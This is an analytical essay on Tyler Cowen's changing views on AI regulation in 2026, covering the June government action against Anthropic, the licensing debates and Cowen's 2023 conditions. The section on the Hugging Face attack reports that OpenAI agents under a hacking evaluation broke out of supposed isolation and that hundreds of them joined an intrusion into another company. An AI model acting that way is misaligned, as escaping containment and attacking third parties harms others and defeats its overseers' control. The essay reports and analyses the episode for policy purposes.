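Cowen warned in 2023 that licensing would turn into political squabbling, and much of what happened in June looks like such squabbling. Adam Thierer thought the administration's priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

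The restrictions on OpenAI are some evidence against a pure vendetta, but they don't make the process look any better. Evans described unqualified officials "banning and unbanning products with no process or transparency". When the models returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*. If a company needs an official's approval before it can sell a model, it needs a licence, even though the 2 June order disclaimed licensing. Lawfare's October analysis likewise concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

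The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* draws a different lesson from the same events, arguing that without a legislative framework, the government can control AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", such as export controls and designating a company as a supply-chain risk. The Spectator Australia compared Anthropic's situation with that of chips and centrifuges, where companies can read the criteria and challenge a decision, whereas Anthropic had no criteria to read.

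The events of 2026 support the council's argument more directly than Cowen's. The country had no AI licensing law, but officials still acted arbitrarily, using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Avoiding a licensing law therefore did not protect anyone from politicised control.

But that also limits the council's point, because Commerce did have a statute and could stretch it to cover a case for which Congress had set no criteria. A new AI law would help only if it limited officials as well as empowering them. An agency with a vague power to license "dangerous" models could have treated Anthropic just as badly, and Cowen could fairly say he had warned about it.

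A law of this kind need not require a licence. A November post on Marginal Revolution quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok on how America regulates cars and aircraft. Carmakers must meet strict federal standards, but they can release a new design without prior approval, and the government imposes recalls and fines if the car fails. Aircraft makers need approval before they do anything with a design, and getting it can take more than a decade. If AI had been regulated like cars, Commerce would have had to name the standard that Fable failed before recalling the model. This approach works badly when the harm comes before the recall, as it might with a model that helps someone release a pathogen.

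Trump has shown little interest in drafting standards. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that in September he dismissed the push for AI guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". That argument would leave the decision to one person, as the June order did.

### Cowen after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In late August Cowen called for "a coordinated national and, indeed, international effort" to limit such episodes, and accepted that it would probably be expensive. A week later,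 in a column he excerpted on Marginal Revolution, he accused the people most worried about the attack of hysteria and asked them for a cost estimate as a share of GDP.

Cowen cited a forecast by the insurer Munich Re that the cyber-insurance market would grow from nearly $15 billion to about $28 billion by 2030, or roughly 13 per cent a year. With Claude's help, he put total American cybersecurity costs at $100 billion to $300 billion. If those costs also doubled, the increase would be about 0.3 to 1 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. He added that large cybersecurity firms lost 8 to 10 per cent of their value after news of the attack and had recovered most of it by early September.

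Asking for numbers is reasonable, but these numbers measure ordinary losses better than rare disasters. A 1 per cent chance of losing half of GDP has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 0.5 per cent, but only the second is a routine expense that insurers can price. Share prices are also hard to interpret, because a wave of attacks makes a security company's old products look weak but also brings it new customers. Cowen is very sceptical of anyone who says that their worry is too big to show up in market prices. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. Someone can expect AI to make a great deal of money and still think that it might end badly.

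The attack also weakens the case for relying on pre-release review. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued that oversight has to cover the advanced systems companies use internally, according to CSET's *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). Neither the June order nor a licence to release models would necessarily cover those internal systems.

That summer, Cowen joined hundreds of economists and technologists in signing a broader statement, which said that policymakers "must act now" to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI to benefit society. The economist Arnold Kling, a fellow free-marketeer, asked in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026* how Cowen could have signed it. The statement is mostly about jobs and incomes, and its signatories, according to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, ranged from Paul Krugman to people at leading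 AI companies. Because its wording suits all of them, it commits Cowen to very little, and certainly not to licensing.

### The 2023 conditions in late 2026

Cowen's 2023 conditions for considering general AI rules concerned AI's best uses, the industry's stability, the risks and the American lead over China.

America's lead over China is the easiest to check. In February Cowen thought China would normally be about a year behind, and in March he wrote on Marginal Revolution that the American lead was "somewhat larger than a model comparison alone might suggest". So by his estimate, American companies have kept their lead. But he also expects China to catch up, and someone who wants to delay regulation can always say that the next few years of the race will be decisive.

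The industry is stable in the sense that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were leading developers in 2023 and still are, but the ranking of their products changes quickly. In February, Cowen thought none of the three was much better than the others. By June, Stratechery found that Fable made its rivals "feel small and dumb".

People know more about the risks than they did in 2023. An AI that broke into another company's computers on its own was a thought experiment then, and Cowen now wants governments to work together against such break-ins. He has also found a gap in existing law. In an essay with Sonia Farrell Pearson, which he quoted on Marginal Revolution in November, he described "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or institution. The owner may have died, be a shell company with no money, or live in North Korea. They expect a period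 in which the law can't resolve such cases. This is a problem for modular regulation, since a medical board or a court needs somebody to hold responsible.

The best uses of AI are far from settled. Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that most people were still using it on their own to save time at work, and that AI would take 10 to 15 years to change the world radically because governments, universities and other large institutions adapt slowly. If general rules have to wait for that, they will not come until between 2036 and 2041. The conditions make more sense for a comprehensive AI code than for a narrow rule. Writing a rule about agents that escape from a developer's test environment, for example, doesn't require knowing how hospitals will best use AI.

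In a post on 22 October, reported in EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), Cowen wrote that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". This is his latest argument for waiting, and it doesn't depend on the conditions. He gave no data and did not say how much oversight would be too little. The argument is open to the same objections as his 2023 case for waiting, that some mistakes can't be repaired and that a serious accident could bring much heavier rules.

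Congress may soon try to regulate AI. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress were keen on heavy AI regulation and that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto.
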